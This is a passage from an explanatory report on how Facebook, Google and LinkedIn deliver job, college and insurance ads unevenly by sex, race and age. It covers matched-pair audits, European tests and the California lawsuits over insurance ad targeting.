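|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 to $0.30 | 50% | 40% | 56% |
| $0.16 to $0.21 | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| $0.17 to $0.20 | 100% | 33% | 75% |

A difference in rivals' prices can have the same effect. If the job ad were worth $0.20 for everyone, but the best rival ad were always worth two cents more for women than for men, the job ad would again win 80% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. Someone who saw only the final audience could not tell whether the prediction or the price caused the difference.

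In *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020) found the same problem in real bidding data for search ads on Yahoo. When the highest bid always won, even users to whom advertisers assigned almost identical values often got very different ads. The researchers also designed an auction that picks the winner partly at random, so that similar users have similar chances of seeing each ad. In their tests, it kept over 90% of the ordinary auction's value across a wide range of settings. The winner-take-all rule therefore turns small differences in bids into large differences in the ads people see, and a platform could reduce this effect with a moderate loss of value.

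A Meta tool that moves an advertiser's budget toward its better-performing ads can also enlarge small differences. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) reports a field experiment with ad photos that differed in skin tone and cropping. When the budget was split equally among one set of four photos, the uncropped photo with light skin cost about 8 cents per "like" and the uncropped one with dark skin cost between 9 and 10 cents. With the tool on, the first got 66% of the budget and the second got 15%. In another set, the photos with dark skin got about half of the budget, so the results do not show a consistent preference for light skin.

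### Can a skew reinforce itself?

A delivery system that learns from clicks could in principle perpetuate its own mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that women have little interest in warehouse work. The platform shows them few warehouse ads, so few women get the chance to click, and the model gets little data that would correct the prediction. If women later lose interest in these jobs because they see so few of them, the prediction may come true.

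The process could also correct itself. If only the most interested women see the ads, they may click at a high rate, and the model may then raise its estimate for women in general. The outcome depends on details of the model that outsiders cannot see.

An algorithm that learns from clicks can deliver ads unevenly, at least in search advertising. For *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising* (2024), Lambrecht and Tucker bought Google ads on searches for 865 full names, some used mainly by Black Americans and some mainly by white Americans. After six weeks, the ads had appeared significantly more often on searches for the Black names, although searchers were about equally likely to click for either group of names.

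Google needed a certain number of searches to rate an ad's quality. It tended to rate these ads poorly and then mostly stop showing them. This happened sooner for the white names because people searched for them more often, so the ads beside the rarer Black names stayed up longer.

Lambrecht and Tucker illustrate the effect of slow learning with a made-up example. If a platform needs 100 people from each group to see a bad ad before rejecting it, the ad will reach a third of a group of 300 but only 3% of a group of 3,000. Slow learning might also have contributed to the arrest ads that Sweeney found beside Black-identifying names, and it would not require prejudice from the advertiser, Google or the people searching.

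This does not show that the skew grows over time. In the Google test, the unevenness came from having too few searches, and it faded as the system adjusted. The smaller group also saw more of the ad, whereas the worry about job ads is that some groups see too few. On Facebook, the invisible pictures show that a skew can begin without any feedback from the ad's own viewers. To prove that skewed delivery makes later predictions more skewed, researchers would have to follow a model through several rounds of training, and the platforms hold the records for that.

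### Is the platform only giving people what they want?

A defender of the platforms could argue that they are not to blame for the skew. Men may be more interested in lumber jobs. If so, Facebook is just reflecting its users' interests, and a woman who would have scrolled past the ad loses nothing by missing it.

Differences in taste are a reasonable explanation for the skew in some ads. Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors targeted the same audience with ads for three lists of the year's best albums. The people who saw the ad were 45% white for the general list, 80% white for the country list and 13% white for the hip-hop list. If musical tastes differ on average between racial groups, the system may be working as intended. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) note in *Into the Unknown* that when groups truly respond at different rates, forcing equal delivery will reduce clicks even if the platform's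 predictions are perfect.

But the argument does not cover skew that comes from prices. Women in the STEM test clicked the ad at least as readily as men but still saw it less. If Lambrecht and Tucker are right, who saw the ad depended on the preferences of other advertisers, such as shops.

Predictions also don't always match what people want. The invisible pictures produced a gap of about 15 percentage points, even though people saw only white squares and had no reason to prefer one to another. That case is artificial, because Facebook's software presumably treated the pictures as visible. But the audience also reversed when ordinary pictures were swapped halfway through a campaign, with no detectable change in how men and women clicked.

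Even accurate predictions would not justify the size of the skew. In the hypothetical auction above, women were 10% less likely than men to click but received half as many impressions. If the platform had shown the ad in proportion to interest, the split would have been much closer to even. Relying on a group average also means that a woman who wants a lumber job may not see the ad, if the model has too little information about her to tell her apart from women who don't.

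She also has no easy way to find out what she is missing. Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors contrast this with older media, where anyone can buy a newspaper or watch a program aimed at somebody else. Facebook users can remove some of the interests the platform has assigned to them, but they can't see or correct its inference that they are not interested in something.

What users want may also differ from what the advertiser wants to achieve. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that used Google search ads to promote advice and grants for small businesses. Women were underrepresented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally so as not to make this worse. Between April and November 2024, the ads went consistently more to users whom Google had labeled male. If this happened because more men were already interested in starting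 a business, the platform would have reflected its users' interests accurately but worked against the purpose of the campaign.

The objection remains partly unanswered for the 2019 job ads. Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors did not measure how many men and women in their audience wanted lumber work, and the true difference may well be large. Their results show that Facebook used a job ad's content to decide who saw it, but not that it skewed delivery more than people's interests or qualifications would warrant. Later audits that paired jobs with similar requirements offer a fairer test.

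## What have audits of job ads found?

Title VII, the main US federal law against discrimination at work, lets employers prefer people who have the qualifications a job requires. It therefore matters legally whether differences in qualifications can explain a skew like the one *Discrimination through optimization* found for lumber and cashier ads. Imana and colleagues expected platforms to use this explanation as a defense and designed their 2021 audit to test it.

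### Pizza and groceries

They advertise two jobs that need the same skills but that men and women currently do in different proportions. Someone who can deliver pizza for Domino's can also deliver groceries for Instacart, but nearly all Domino's drivers are men, and more than half of Instacart's are women. If a platform shows the Instacart ad to a larger share of women than the Domino's ad, differences in qualifications can't explain it. The algorithm may instead have learned the existing pattern from data about who responded to similar ads before.

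The researchers also advertised a pair of software jobs in the San Francisco area and a pair of sales jobs in North Carolina. Most of the North Carolina voters in the audience were probably not software engineers, but they were equally unqualified for both software jobs, so the two ads can still be compared.

All the ads linked to real vacancies. The Facebook ads for drivers and sales staff showed a company logo or an office, so a worker's appearance could not influence who saw them. The researchers repeated every test on three audiences, which gave nine comparisons per platform. The table shows in how many of these the proportions of men and women who saw the two ads differed significantly.

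| Pair of jobs | Women in the existing workforces | Facebook, asking for conversions | Facebook, asking for reach | LinkedIn, asking for applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver: Domino's and Instacart | 2% and over 50% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer: Nvidia and Netflix | 14–19% and 35% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate: Leith Automotive and Reeds Jewelers | 18% and 62% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

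Some of the workforce figures are rough. The one for Domino's comes from a British pay report, and those for sales staff cover car dealerships and jewelry stores in general. But a badly chosen pair of ads would have made a skew harder to find, not created one.

When the researchers asked Facebook to optimize for conversions, as an employer looking for applicants probably would, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew. Each time, the ad for the employer with more women reached a larger share of women. For the sales jobs, z was at least 11, compared with a significance threshold of 1.96. If each ad had 4,000 impressions, for example, a z of 11 would mean a gap of about 12 percentage points.

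On LinkedIn, only one comparison was significant, and only barely (z = 2.15). Nine tests would produce at least one significant result about 37% of the time even if there were no skew. The direction of the gap is also unclear. The paper calls it the opposite of what the researchers expected, but also says that more women saw the jeweler's ad, which is what they had predicted.

The LinkedIn tests were too small to rule out a moderate skew. LinkedIn hides the location of an ad's viewers in any county where it had two or fewer, and the researchers needed the location to infer a viewer's sex. For one of the three audiences, this left them without a sex for between 31% and 44% of each ad's impressions. The rest divided as follows:

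- Women received 49% of the impressions for the Domino's ad and 54% for the Instacart ad.
- They received 53% for both software ads.
- They received 52% for the car dealer's ad and 46% for the jeweler's, the reverse of the pattern in the workforce.

The gap between the two delivery ads gives a z of about 1.6, so it could easily be chance. A test of this size would usually miss a real gap of five points, but it would very probably detect one of 15 points. LinkedIn may therefore skew job ads somewhat, but these tests provide no evidence of a large skew.

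### Does the advertiser's goal explain it?

Facebook could say the skew came from the advertiser's choice to ask for conversions. To test this, Imana and colleagues ran the same pairs again on Facebook, this time asking for *reach*, which means showing the ad to as many people as possible.

The gaps shrank for all three kinds of job, but seven of the nine comparisons were still significant. Asking for conversions therefore seems to add to the skew but not to be its only cause. The researchers ran the two sets of ads at different times, so the comparison between goals is less tightly controlled than the comparison within each pair.

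The researchers conclude that Facebook is responsible for any skew that remains when an advertiser asks only for reach. This is a reasonable claim about what caused the skew, since the employer in that case has expressed no preference about who responds. The researchers take no position on whether Facebook is legally responsible.

### Qualified or interested?

The control for qualifications works better for some pairs than for others. Piotr Sapiezynski worked on the 2019 audit but not on this one. He said in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* that someone could argue that selling cars and selling jewelry require different qualifications, but that the differences between delivering pizza and delivering groceries are negligible. The delivery pair is therefore the most convincing of the three, and it showed a significant skew in all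 three conversion tests.

But people who are equally able to do a job may not be equally interested in it. Women may prefer delivering groceries, or may know Instacart better because they shop there. If so, the same skew would appear even if Facebook's predictions were accurate. The audit did not measure what the people in its audience wanted.

In reply, a Facebook spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the system uses many signals to show people the ads "they will be most interested in". The spokesperson added that the company understood the concerns and had teams working on fairness in ads. Facebook defended the skew as a reflection of users' interests, an explanation the audit had not ruled out, but it did not address the finding about qualifications.

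Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, acknowledged to The Intercept that users' past behavior might cause the skew. But she argued that Facebook may then be serving its own business interests by overruling advertisers who want a broad and diverse audience. The tests with the reach goal support this argument better than those with the conversion goal, because the researchers asked for a broad audience only in the reach tests.

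Korolova also told MIT Technology Review that Facebook's ad delivery had not noticeably changed since the 2019 audit. Meta has since extended its VRS to job ads in the United States, so the 2021 results may not describe how it delivers those ads now.

### Ordinary job ads outside the United States

Two European groups took a simpler approach. They advertised jobs with strong gender stereotypes to all adults in a country and looked at who saw each ad, without trying to match qualifications.

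In a test published in 2020 as *Automated discrimination*, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, advertised six kinds of job on Facebook and Google in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland: machine learning developer, truck driver, hairdresser, child care worker, legal counsel and nurse. Each ad had a picture related to the job and linked to real openings on the job site Indeed.

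In Germany, Facebook showed the truck driver ad to 4,864 men and 386 women (93% male). It showed the child care ad, which ran at the same time, to 6,456 women and 258 men (96% female).

AlgorithmWatch then varied a truck driver ad in France. One version used a form of "truck driver" that covers both sexes, and another used only the feminine form. Other versions replaced the picture of a truck with one of a country road or cosmetics. The picture had more influence than the wording on who saw the ad, as in the 2019 audit in the United States.

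On Google, the gap between the ads most skewed toward men and toward women never exceeded 20 percentage points, and the pattern was inconsistent. In Germany, the truck driver ad reached the largest share of women. But AlgorithmWatch had to set its own limit on the price of a click on Google, while Facebook decided how much to bid, so the smaller skew on Google might come from the bidding method.

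The campaign group Global Witness ran a similar test on Facebook in the UK in 2021. According to *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group* (Richardson, 2021), the group advertised four real vacancies from Indeed and required only that viewers be adults in the UK. It later repeated the test in France, the Netherlands, Ireland, India and South Africa, and ran new ads in the UK. Global Witness explains in *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) that it set the ads' goal so that Facebook would look for people likely to click through to the advertised website.

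| Job | Country | Who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | UK (2021) | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | UK (2021) | 95% women |
| Pilot | UK (2021) | 75% men |
| Psychologist | UK (2021) | 77% women |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% women |
| Chef | Netherlands | 79% men |
| Pilot | France | 25% women |
| Psychologist | France | 12% men |
| Psychologist | India | 39% women |
| Pilot | South Africa | 45% women |

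The news site Ekklesia reported that, across the six countries in the later tests, men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanic ads and women 78.6% of the audience for preschool teacher ads. The figures for India and South Africa come from Duffy and Dotto's (2023) CNN coverage of the research. A test in Indonesia failed because Facebook could not identify the sex of many viewers.

The exceptions suggest that Facebook does not apply one stereotype per job worldwide. They are hard to interpret further because Global Witness did not know how many men and women could have seen each ad. For example, if only 30% of the Indian adults using Facebook during the test were women, an audience that was 39% female would be skewed toward women, as in Europe.

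Facebook's answers to Global Witness dealt mainly with targeting. In 2021, the company said it was reviewing the findings and considering whether to extend its US and Canadian limits on targeting to other regions. By 2023, it had extended them to more than 40 European countries and territories, including France and the Netherlands, and it cited these limits in its reply to the new results. But Global Witness had not targeted its ads by sex, so a ban on doing so could not have changed who saw them.

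Regulators later relied on this kind of evidence. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's delivery of job ads discriminates indirectly by sex, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. The French rights watchdog reached the same conclusion in October 2025, which Meta rejected (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

### How much of a 96% skew is left?

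The European tests show how lopsided the audience for a fairly ordinary job ad can be. The 2021 audit cannot show this, because the researchers removed the pictures of people and work that employers tend to use, and compared the audiences of two ads with each other instead of with the eligible audience.

The European tests have the opposite weakness. Suppose that 95% of trained mechanics in the UK are men. An audience that is 96% male would then closely match the pool of qualified people, and a garage looking for an experienced mechanic would have little reason to complain. The argument is weaker for a trainee position, which needs no experience.

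The 2021 audit shows that Facebook can skew a job ad's audience by more than qualifications explain. Neither kind of test shows how much of a skew like 96% would remain after accounting for qualifications. To find out, auditors could run matched pairs of ads with realistic pictures and compare both audiences with the people who were online and eligible to see the ads, but only the platform knows who those people were.

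### The same method with race and colleges

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) looked for racial skew on Meta using realistic ads for colleges rather than jobs. They paired each for-profit college with a public one. Black students make up 25% of students at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones.

The researchers chose colleges that offer online, part-time degrees, so that distance would matter less, and that admit roughly half of their applicants or more. They matched three pairs:

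- Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are.
- American InterContinental University (29%) and Fort Hays State University (2%).
- Monroe College (42%) and Arizona State University (7%).

As in earlier audits, the researchers built the audience from voter records so that a viewer's location indicated their race. With neutral ads, Meta showed the for-profit college's ad to a larger share of Black users, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. The skew increased when the researchers switched to the kind of ads the colleges use.

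This suggests that audits using neutral pictures, including the 2021 test of job ads, may understate the skew that real advertisers get. But part of the increase comes from the advertiser's own choice of picture and wording, so it is harder to tell how much of the skew the platform causes.

A woman who isn't shown a job ad loses a chance to apply, but a Black student may be harmed by seeing a college ad if it leads to an expensive degree of little value. The researchers therefore also tested ads for three for-profit colleges whose recruitment or marketing had attracted legal scrutiny. Meta showed those ads, too, to relatively more Black users than the ads for public colleges.

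The colleges are less closely matched than the delivery jobs. They may differ in academic rank, and a Black user may know Strayer better because friends or relatives studied there. Imana and colleagues reduced the influence of such ties by avoiding elite colleges and by advertising in states with no particular connection to the advertised colleges, but could not eliminate it.

Neither the 2019 audit nor Kaplan and colleagues controlled for qualifications in this way when they studied race in the delivery of job ads. To repeat the college test with jobs, an auditor would need pairs of employers that require the same skills but differ in the racial make-up of their workforces. Imana and colleagues had trouble finding public data of this kind even for sex.

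### When the employer picks the picture

The audits above used ads that researchers had designed. In *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, Rao and Korolova (2023) studied ads that employers ran. In January 2023, they collected the active Facebook ads of hundreds of US advertisers looking for truck drivers or nurses, and recorded the apparent sex of the workers in the pictures.

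Of the 159 truck driver advertisers whose pictures included people, 90 (57%) showed only men. Of the 259 nurse advertisers, 108 (42%) showed only women. Many of these advertisers used a single picture, which will often show just one person. Among those that used at least 15 different images, just four of 29 truck driver advertisers showed only men, and one of 19 nurse advertisers showed only women.

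Rao and Korolova argue that showing only one sex in a job ad is almost equivalent to targeting that sex, and they describe the practice as widespread discrimination. The figures support a milder reading, because on average the pictures were less one-sided than the occupations. About 92% of US truck drivers are men, so if each employer had pictured one driver chosen at random, about 92% of single-picture campaigns would have shown a man. The actual figure was 76%. Among the advertisers with the most pictures, 83% of the truck driver images that included people showed men, and 71% of the nurse images showed women, although about 88% of nurses are women.

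A picture can put people off even if it accurately reflects the workforce. Rao and Korolova cite research that links the people shown on recruitment websites to who applies. They also point to the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch, which agreed in a 2004 settlement to make its marketing more diverse. A woman who sees only male drivers might decide the job is not for her. That would reduce applications from women even if men and women saw the ad equally often, so a system that only balances impressions, such as the VRS, would not prevent it.

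The effect of pictures on ad delivery is less certain. When Kaplan and colleagues put artificial faces in job ads, the race of the face changed who saw the ads, but the sex of the face had no significant effect. A picture of a male driver may therefore have more effect on which women apply than on which women see the ad. By choosing the race of the person pictured, an employer can affect both who sees the ad and who applies.

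Rao and Korolova found little sign that employers favored white people in job ad pictures. The researchers compared the pictures used by 15 advertisers, including Uber, UPS and the New York police, with the US workforce in the same occupations. Twelve advertisers showed a smaller share of white people than the workforce has, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. Eight showed a larger share of Black people, and one showed a smaller share. The researchers picked these advertisers themselves, so the results may not be typical.

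The job site Monster.com changed the pictures in its ads within a year. In 2021, the people in its ads for technicians were 64% white and 28% women, while those in its ads for security officers were 33% white and 49% women. By 2022, most of its ads used a single picture of a diverse group, and the figures were nearly the same for every occupation. If the results with artificial faces apply here, the 2021 ads for technicians probably reached a smaller share of Black users than they would have with the later picture.

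### Age

The evidence on age is much weaker than the evidence on sex. In 2019, Global Witness looked up one of Facebook's own job ads in the company's Ad Library. Only 3% of the people who saw it were 55 or older, compared with nearly 20% of Facebook's UK users. Facebook showed the ad most often to men aged 25 to 34.

This was not an experiment. Facebook was both the advertiser and the platform, and its recruiters may have targeted younger people, which the rules allowed in the UK at the time. In 2021, Global Witness submitted two test ads, one that excluded women and one that excluded people over 55. Facebook approved both after asking the group to confirm that it would not discriminate. Global Witness withdrew the ads before anyone saw them.

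A complaint by the group Real Women in Trucking gives a similar example from the United States. It says that only 11% of the audience for a truck driver ad was aged 55 or over. According to the law firm Gupta Wessler, that age group makes up 28% of users interested in job hunting. But complainants choose striking examples, and this one does not separate the platform's influence from differences in qualifications or interest.

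Facebook reports the age of an ad's viewers, so age should be easier to test than race. An auditor could pair two employers that need the same skills, one with a younger workforce and one with an older one. The 2021 researchers suggested extending their method to age, which their voter records already included.

### Other platforms, and whether anyone gets hired

Most of this evidence concerns Facebook. The LinkedIn result covers only sex and comes from ads for three pairs of jobs, shown to an audience in one US state during one month of 2021. The evidence on Google consists of AlgorithmWatch's inconsistent results and the older experiment with automated browsers, which could not establish who caused the difference. The more recent Google campaign that Corpus and Koenecke studied promoted support for small businesses, so it is only indirect evidence about jobs. None of these researchers ran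 job ads on TikTok, Snapchat or X.

The matched-pair test of job ads also compared only men and women. It did not examine race, age or disability, or groups that combine several traits, such as older Black women, who might fare worse than the results for each trait alone would suggest.

None of the audits tracked whether people who saw an ad went on to apply for the job or be hired. Skewed delivery could have a considerable effect on applications and hiring, since a study Facebook commissioned in 2018, which Rao and Korolova cite, found that one in four people in the United States had searched for or found a job on the platform. But the skew in an ad's audience is a poor guide to the size of that effect.

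Suppose 10,000 people see a warehouse ad and 90% of them are men. If 1% of each sex apply, women submit 10 of the 100 applications. If Facebook has picked out the women who are most interested, and 3% of them apply while the men's rate stays at 1%, women submit 30 of 120, or a quarter. Some of the women who never saw the ad will find the same vacancy on a job site, so the employer may lose fewer female applicants than either figure suggests.

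An employer could measure the effect by advertising the same vacancy in two sets of similar towns, with ordinary delivery in one set and delivery balanced by sex in the other. It would then count all applications and hires, including those from other channels. This would cost far more than the $50 per ad that the 2021 researchers spent, because few people who see a job ad apply and fewer still get the job. It would also need the platform's help, since an employer cannot balance an ad's delivery on its own.

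## What is known about insurance ads?

There have been more lawsuits over insurance ads than measurements of their delivery. Plaintiffs have accused platforms and insurers of keeping ads from women and older people. Imana and colleagues included one insurance ad in their 2025 test of Meta's VRS and found a large racial skew, but they did not test age. They say earlier research had not studied insurance or financial products.

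The lawsuits are useful mainly for their legal arguments. In the two most important rulings, California courts let cases against Facebook and Google go ahead. When a court decides whether a case can go ahead, it has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so neither ruling established that anyone discriminated.

### One insurance ad and one financial ad

Imana and colleagues ran six ads, each with and without the VRS. One was for insurance, one for a financial product, two for colleges, one for golf and one for a hair product. Each audience was a list of North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Running the insurance ad without the VRS showed how Meta delivers it when nothing corrects the outcome.

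The researchers measured race in three runs of each ad. They estimated that the eligible audience was 42% Black and 58% white. In all 18 runs without the VRS, the racial make-up of the audience differed from that estimate by more than ten percentage points. The insurance ad's audience was therefore either more than 52% Black or less than 32% Black in each of its three runs, and the same is true of the financial ad. The measure gives only the size of the difference, so it does not show which group saw more of either ad.

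Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. With about 1,500 impressions per ad, chance would typically move the Black share by a little over one percentage point, or somewhat more if people saw the ad repeatedly.

The estimate of the eligible audience is less certain. Meta doesn't publish the real figure, so the researchers averaged the audiences of all the ads that ran with the VRS, assuming that the system works as intended. An error in this estimate could make the skew look larger or smaller than it was. If the eligible audience was actually 47% Black instead of 42%, an ad audience that was 53% Black would be six points above it instead of 11, and one that was 31% Black would be 16 points below it instead of 11.

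Each product also had only one ad, and an insurance ad with a different picture might have reached a different audience. The results don't suggest that insurance is unusual, since all six ads passed the ten-point mark, including those for golf and the hair product, which the researchers chose because they expected a skew.

Sex made much less difference. In 15 of the 18 runs that measured it, the audience was within five percentage points of the estimated 45% men and 55% women, even without the VRS.

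An auditor could test for age skew with a matched pair of ads, like the Domino's and Instacart pair. The ads would need to come from two life insurers that offer similar policies to the same age groups but have existing customers of different ages.

### What Liapes alleged

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman without life insurance, sued Facebook in California in 2020. She said that she wanted to learn about insurance from ads in her news feed but that Facebook had kept some from her because of her age or sex. Her original complaint covered financial services in general, and she later narrowed it to insurance.

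The *Opiotennione et al v Facebook Inc complaint* (2019) had already made a similar argument about mortgages, loans, bank accounts, insurance and investments. It accused Facebook of discriminating and of helping financial companies discriminate. This appears to be the federal case that Liapes's lawyers brought with the same claims as her original complaint, and that a court dismissed before she filed the narrower version.

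Liapes's complaint covers three parts of Facebook's ad system, which differ in who makes the decision. The table is based on the California Court of Appeal's description of the complaint in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023).

| Part of the system | What Liapes alleged | Who chose the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender settings | Insurers used menus that Facebook provided to leave out women or older people. | The insurer, with Facebook's encouragement |
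| Lookalike Audiences | Facebook used age and gender to find people who resembled an insurer's customers. | Facebook, starting from the insurer's list |
| Delivery algorithm | Facebook relied heavily on age and gender to pick viewers, even when an insurer targeted everyone. | Facebook |

Her most specific evidence concerns the settings. She named three life insurance ads:

- An ad for Ladder went only to people aged 25 to 45.
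- An ad for Health IQ went only to men aged 30 to 64.
- An ad for National Family Assurance went only to men aged 30 to 49.

Liapes was 48, which made her too old for the first ad but put her within the age range of the other two. If her account is right, she did not see those two because she is a woman. She also listed eight ads for car insurance or for comparing car insurance prices.

Facebook's default settings included all adults. But Liapes pointed to training material in which Facebook suggested that a business with mostly female customers might "set your audience to reach women and exclude men".

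The concern with Lookalike Audiences is that they can copy an imbalance in an advertiser's customer list. If an insurer uploads a list of customers who are mostly young men, and Facebook uses age and sex to find similar people, the new audience will also be mostly young men. Liapes believed that the Ladder ad also used this tool.

Her evidence on the delivery algorithm was less direct. She cited a finding that ad delivery was skewed despite neutral targeting. Her wording matches *Discrimination through optimization*, which tested ads for jobs and homes but not for insurance. She also cited a study of more than 100,000 Facebook ads, which found that credit ads tended to reach more men than women. Credit is closer to insurance than jobs or housing are, but people may respond differently to credit ads and insurance ads.

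### Dismissal and appeal

Liapes sued under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a California law that requires businesses to give everyone full and equal service. The act names characteristics such as sex and race, and courts have extended it to age. In general it covers only intentional discrimination, not disparate impact.

The trial court dismissed the case. It held that Facebook's targeting tools were neutral, because by default they included everyone, and that Liapes had not shown that Facebook knowingly helped insurers discriminate. It disregarded her claims about the delivery algorithm because it thought she had contradicted herself by saying first that the algorithm served advertisers' goals and later that it served Facebook's revenue. The court also held that Section 230 protected Facebook. This US law shields online services from many claims over content that others supply.

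The Court of Appeal reversed all of this in September 2023. It found no contradiction in the claims about the algorithm, since Facebook earns more when it finds people who will click on its customers' ads. It also held that a tool that expressly uses age and sex is not neutral, even if its purpose is to make ads more effective. A business may give a discount to anyone with a coupon, because any customer could bring one, but it may not limit a discount to women.

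The decision on the delivery algorithm therefore depends heavily on Liapes's claim that the algorithm itself uses age and sex. If it uses only proxies, Facebook could argue that the practice is neutral and that the act does not cover it. The court noted that unequal effects can help prove intent, so an audit of insurance ads would still be useful evidence.

The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Techdirt's *Another California Court Has Now Broken Media Advertising* (2026). The reversal allowed Liapes to pursue her case in the trial court, where she would have to prove her claims. When business groups criticized the decision in August 2026, they cited no later ruling in the case.

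### Suing the insurer instead

Other plaintiffs have since used the decision against insurers. A class action against Next Insurance relies on *Liapes* but does not name Facebook as a defendant (PropertyCasualty360, *Class action alleges insurer excluded women from advertisements*, 2025). In March 2025, another plaintiff sued Lemonade, alleging that it used Meta's audience settings to keep its ads from women and older people (*Class Action Lawsuit Claims Lemonade Illegally Excludes Older, Female Facebook Users*).

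Suing an insurer over skewed ad delivery makes more sense if the insurer's settings caused the skew than if the platform's algorithm did. In October 2025, a California appeal court ruled against a Facebook user who had sued Woodbury University over its ads. The user alleged that Facebook's delivery algorithm discriminated regardless of the audience the university chose. The court held that this allegation could not show that the university had helped Facebook to discriminate, according to a passage that law professor Eric Goldman quotes in *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn't Get Wanted (?) Ads* (2025).

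### The case against Google

Two web users over 60, Richard Haynie and Constance Adler Galloway, are suing Google and YouTube under the same California law. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group that supports Google, they object to advertisers using Google's tools to aim certain insurance and banking ads at younger people. By this account, the case is mainly about targeting. The group says *Liapes* differs partly because Facebook required every advertiser to select an age range and gender, and because Facebook's own modeling allegedly skewed delivery.

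On June 11, 2026, Judge Beth McGowen of the Santa Clara County Superior Court let the case proceed. She accepted that a business may sometimes charge age groups different prices, but held that this did not extend to "differential advertising". She also found that Google had not shown, as a matter of law, that the alleged discrimination was lawful. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that this wrongly puts the burden on the business, because plaintiffs must allege that a distinction is arbitrary before a business has to defend it.

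Google asked the state's Court of Appeal to overturn the order without waiting for a trial, and the request was still pending in mid-August 2026. Several industry groups supported the request. In *Amicus Curiae Letter of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026), the technology trade group CCIA argues that Section 230 protects Google because it offers the same tools to every advertiser. In *Application for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), the advertising groups IAB and NAI argue that age-based targeting benefits consumers.

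The possible damages help explain the industry's concern. The act sets a minimum of $4,000 per violation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Application for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), calculates that 1,000 people who each missed one ad could claim at least $4 million, and says they would not have to prove that they lost anything by missing it.

### Is missing an ad an injury?

Goldman, one of the strongest critics of the 2023 decision, argues in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* that the court confused showing an ad with selling a product. An insurer that doesn't show Liapes an ad may still sell her a policy if she visits its website. Goldman also argues that nobody is entitled to receive every ad, and doubts that people shop for life insurance by waiting for Facebook ads.

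The Court of Appeal answered that losing information about an offer can itself be an injury. Liapes said insurance offers often change or expire, so people who see them sooner have an advantage. She also said that she would have qualified for the policies and that she had to look for information elsewhere. Facebook replied that insurers might have shown women and older people different ads that were just as good, or better. The court held this was a factual dispute to be resolved later in the case.

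Goldman's distinction applies better to an insurer than to Facebook. An insurer's service is insurance, which it may be willing to sell to anyone who asks. But Facebook's service to its users is Facebook itself, including the ads, and the court noted that Facebook admitted this. Gupta Wessler's brief for Liapes, *Plaintiff Appellants Opening Brief* (2023), likewise describes insurance ads as a benefit that Facebook provides to its customers.

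How much a person loses by missing an insurance ad depends on what they would have bought without it. If Liapes could find an equally good policy in ten minutes on a comparison site, she lost little. She may have lost a lot if the ad offered a lower price that she would not have found elsewhere, or would have prompted her to buy cover she needed. A researcher could measure this loss by showing insurance ads to a random half of a group and comparing how many people in each half bought a policy and what they paid.

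### If insurers can price by age, why not advertise by age?

Life insurers routinely charge different prices based on age and sex. Goldman argues that the court ignored this. The Chamber of Commerce makes a similar point about the Google case, saying that an insurer could lawfully charge a 65-year-old a different premium, but a broker who advertised that product to 65-year-olds would risk a class action.

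But charging different prices can also give an insurer a reason to advertise to everyone. If older customers are more likely to die during the policy, the insurer can charge them enough to cover the extra risk, which is then no longer a reason to hide the offer from them. Goldman acknowledges that accurate prices could make customers of every age and sex equally profitable, but lists other reasons for an insurer to prefer some of them. For example, some customers may be more likely to renew or to buy several policies.

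Suppose an insurer expects to make $500 from each policy it sells, whatever the customer's age, because it has set its prices accurately. One in 10,000 ad impressions leads to a sale among younger adults, compared with one in 20,000 among older adults. A thousand impressions then bring in $50 from the younger group and $25 from the older one. If a thousand impressions cost $20, advertising to either group is profitable, but an insurer with a small budget will spend all of it on the younger group. It leaves out older people because they respond less often, which is unrelated to its right to charge them more.

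A delivery algorithm that selects likely buyers can produce the same result even if the insurer targets every adult. The pricing argument therefore does little to justify skewed delivery. A platform would have to defend its predictions about who will respond, and under *Liapes*, wanting to earn more is not a sufficient defense for treating people differently by age or sex.

California law also sometimes forbids charging different prices by age. In 2018, an appeal court held that the dating app Tinder's alleged practice of charging users over 30 more for a premium service violated the Unruh Act. According to Justia's summary, the court objected that Tinder had relied on an arbitrary generalization about older users' incomes. An insurer has a better argument, because it can show that its costs rise with age. Courts have also allowed a bank to offer older people higher interest rates, reasoning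 that public policy supports helping them.

The Washington Legal Foundation asks how a bank could lawfully offer a special account to older customers but not advertise it to them. This is a good objection to a rule against all targeting of ads by age, since a 30-year-old who cannot open the account loses nothing by missing the ad. But Liapes's case is different because she said she qualified for the insurance policies whose ads she missed.

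The hardest cases are products that anyone can buy but that mainly suit people of a certain age. The Chamber of Commerce gives the example of term life insurance for young parents, who have many years of premiums ahead of them. A 48-year-old with young children may want the same policy, but an insurer that advertises to everyone will pay to reach many people who don't want it.

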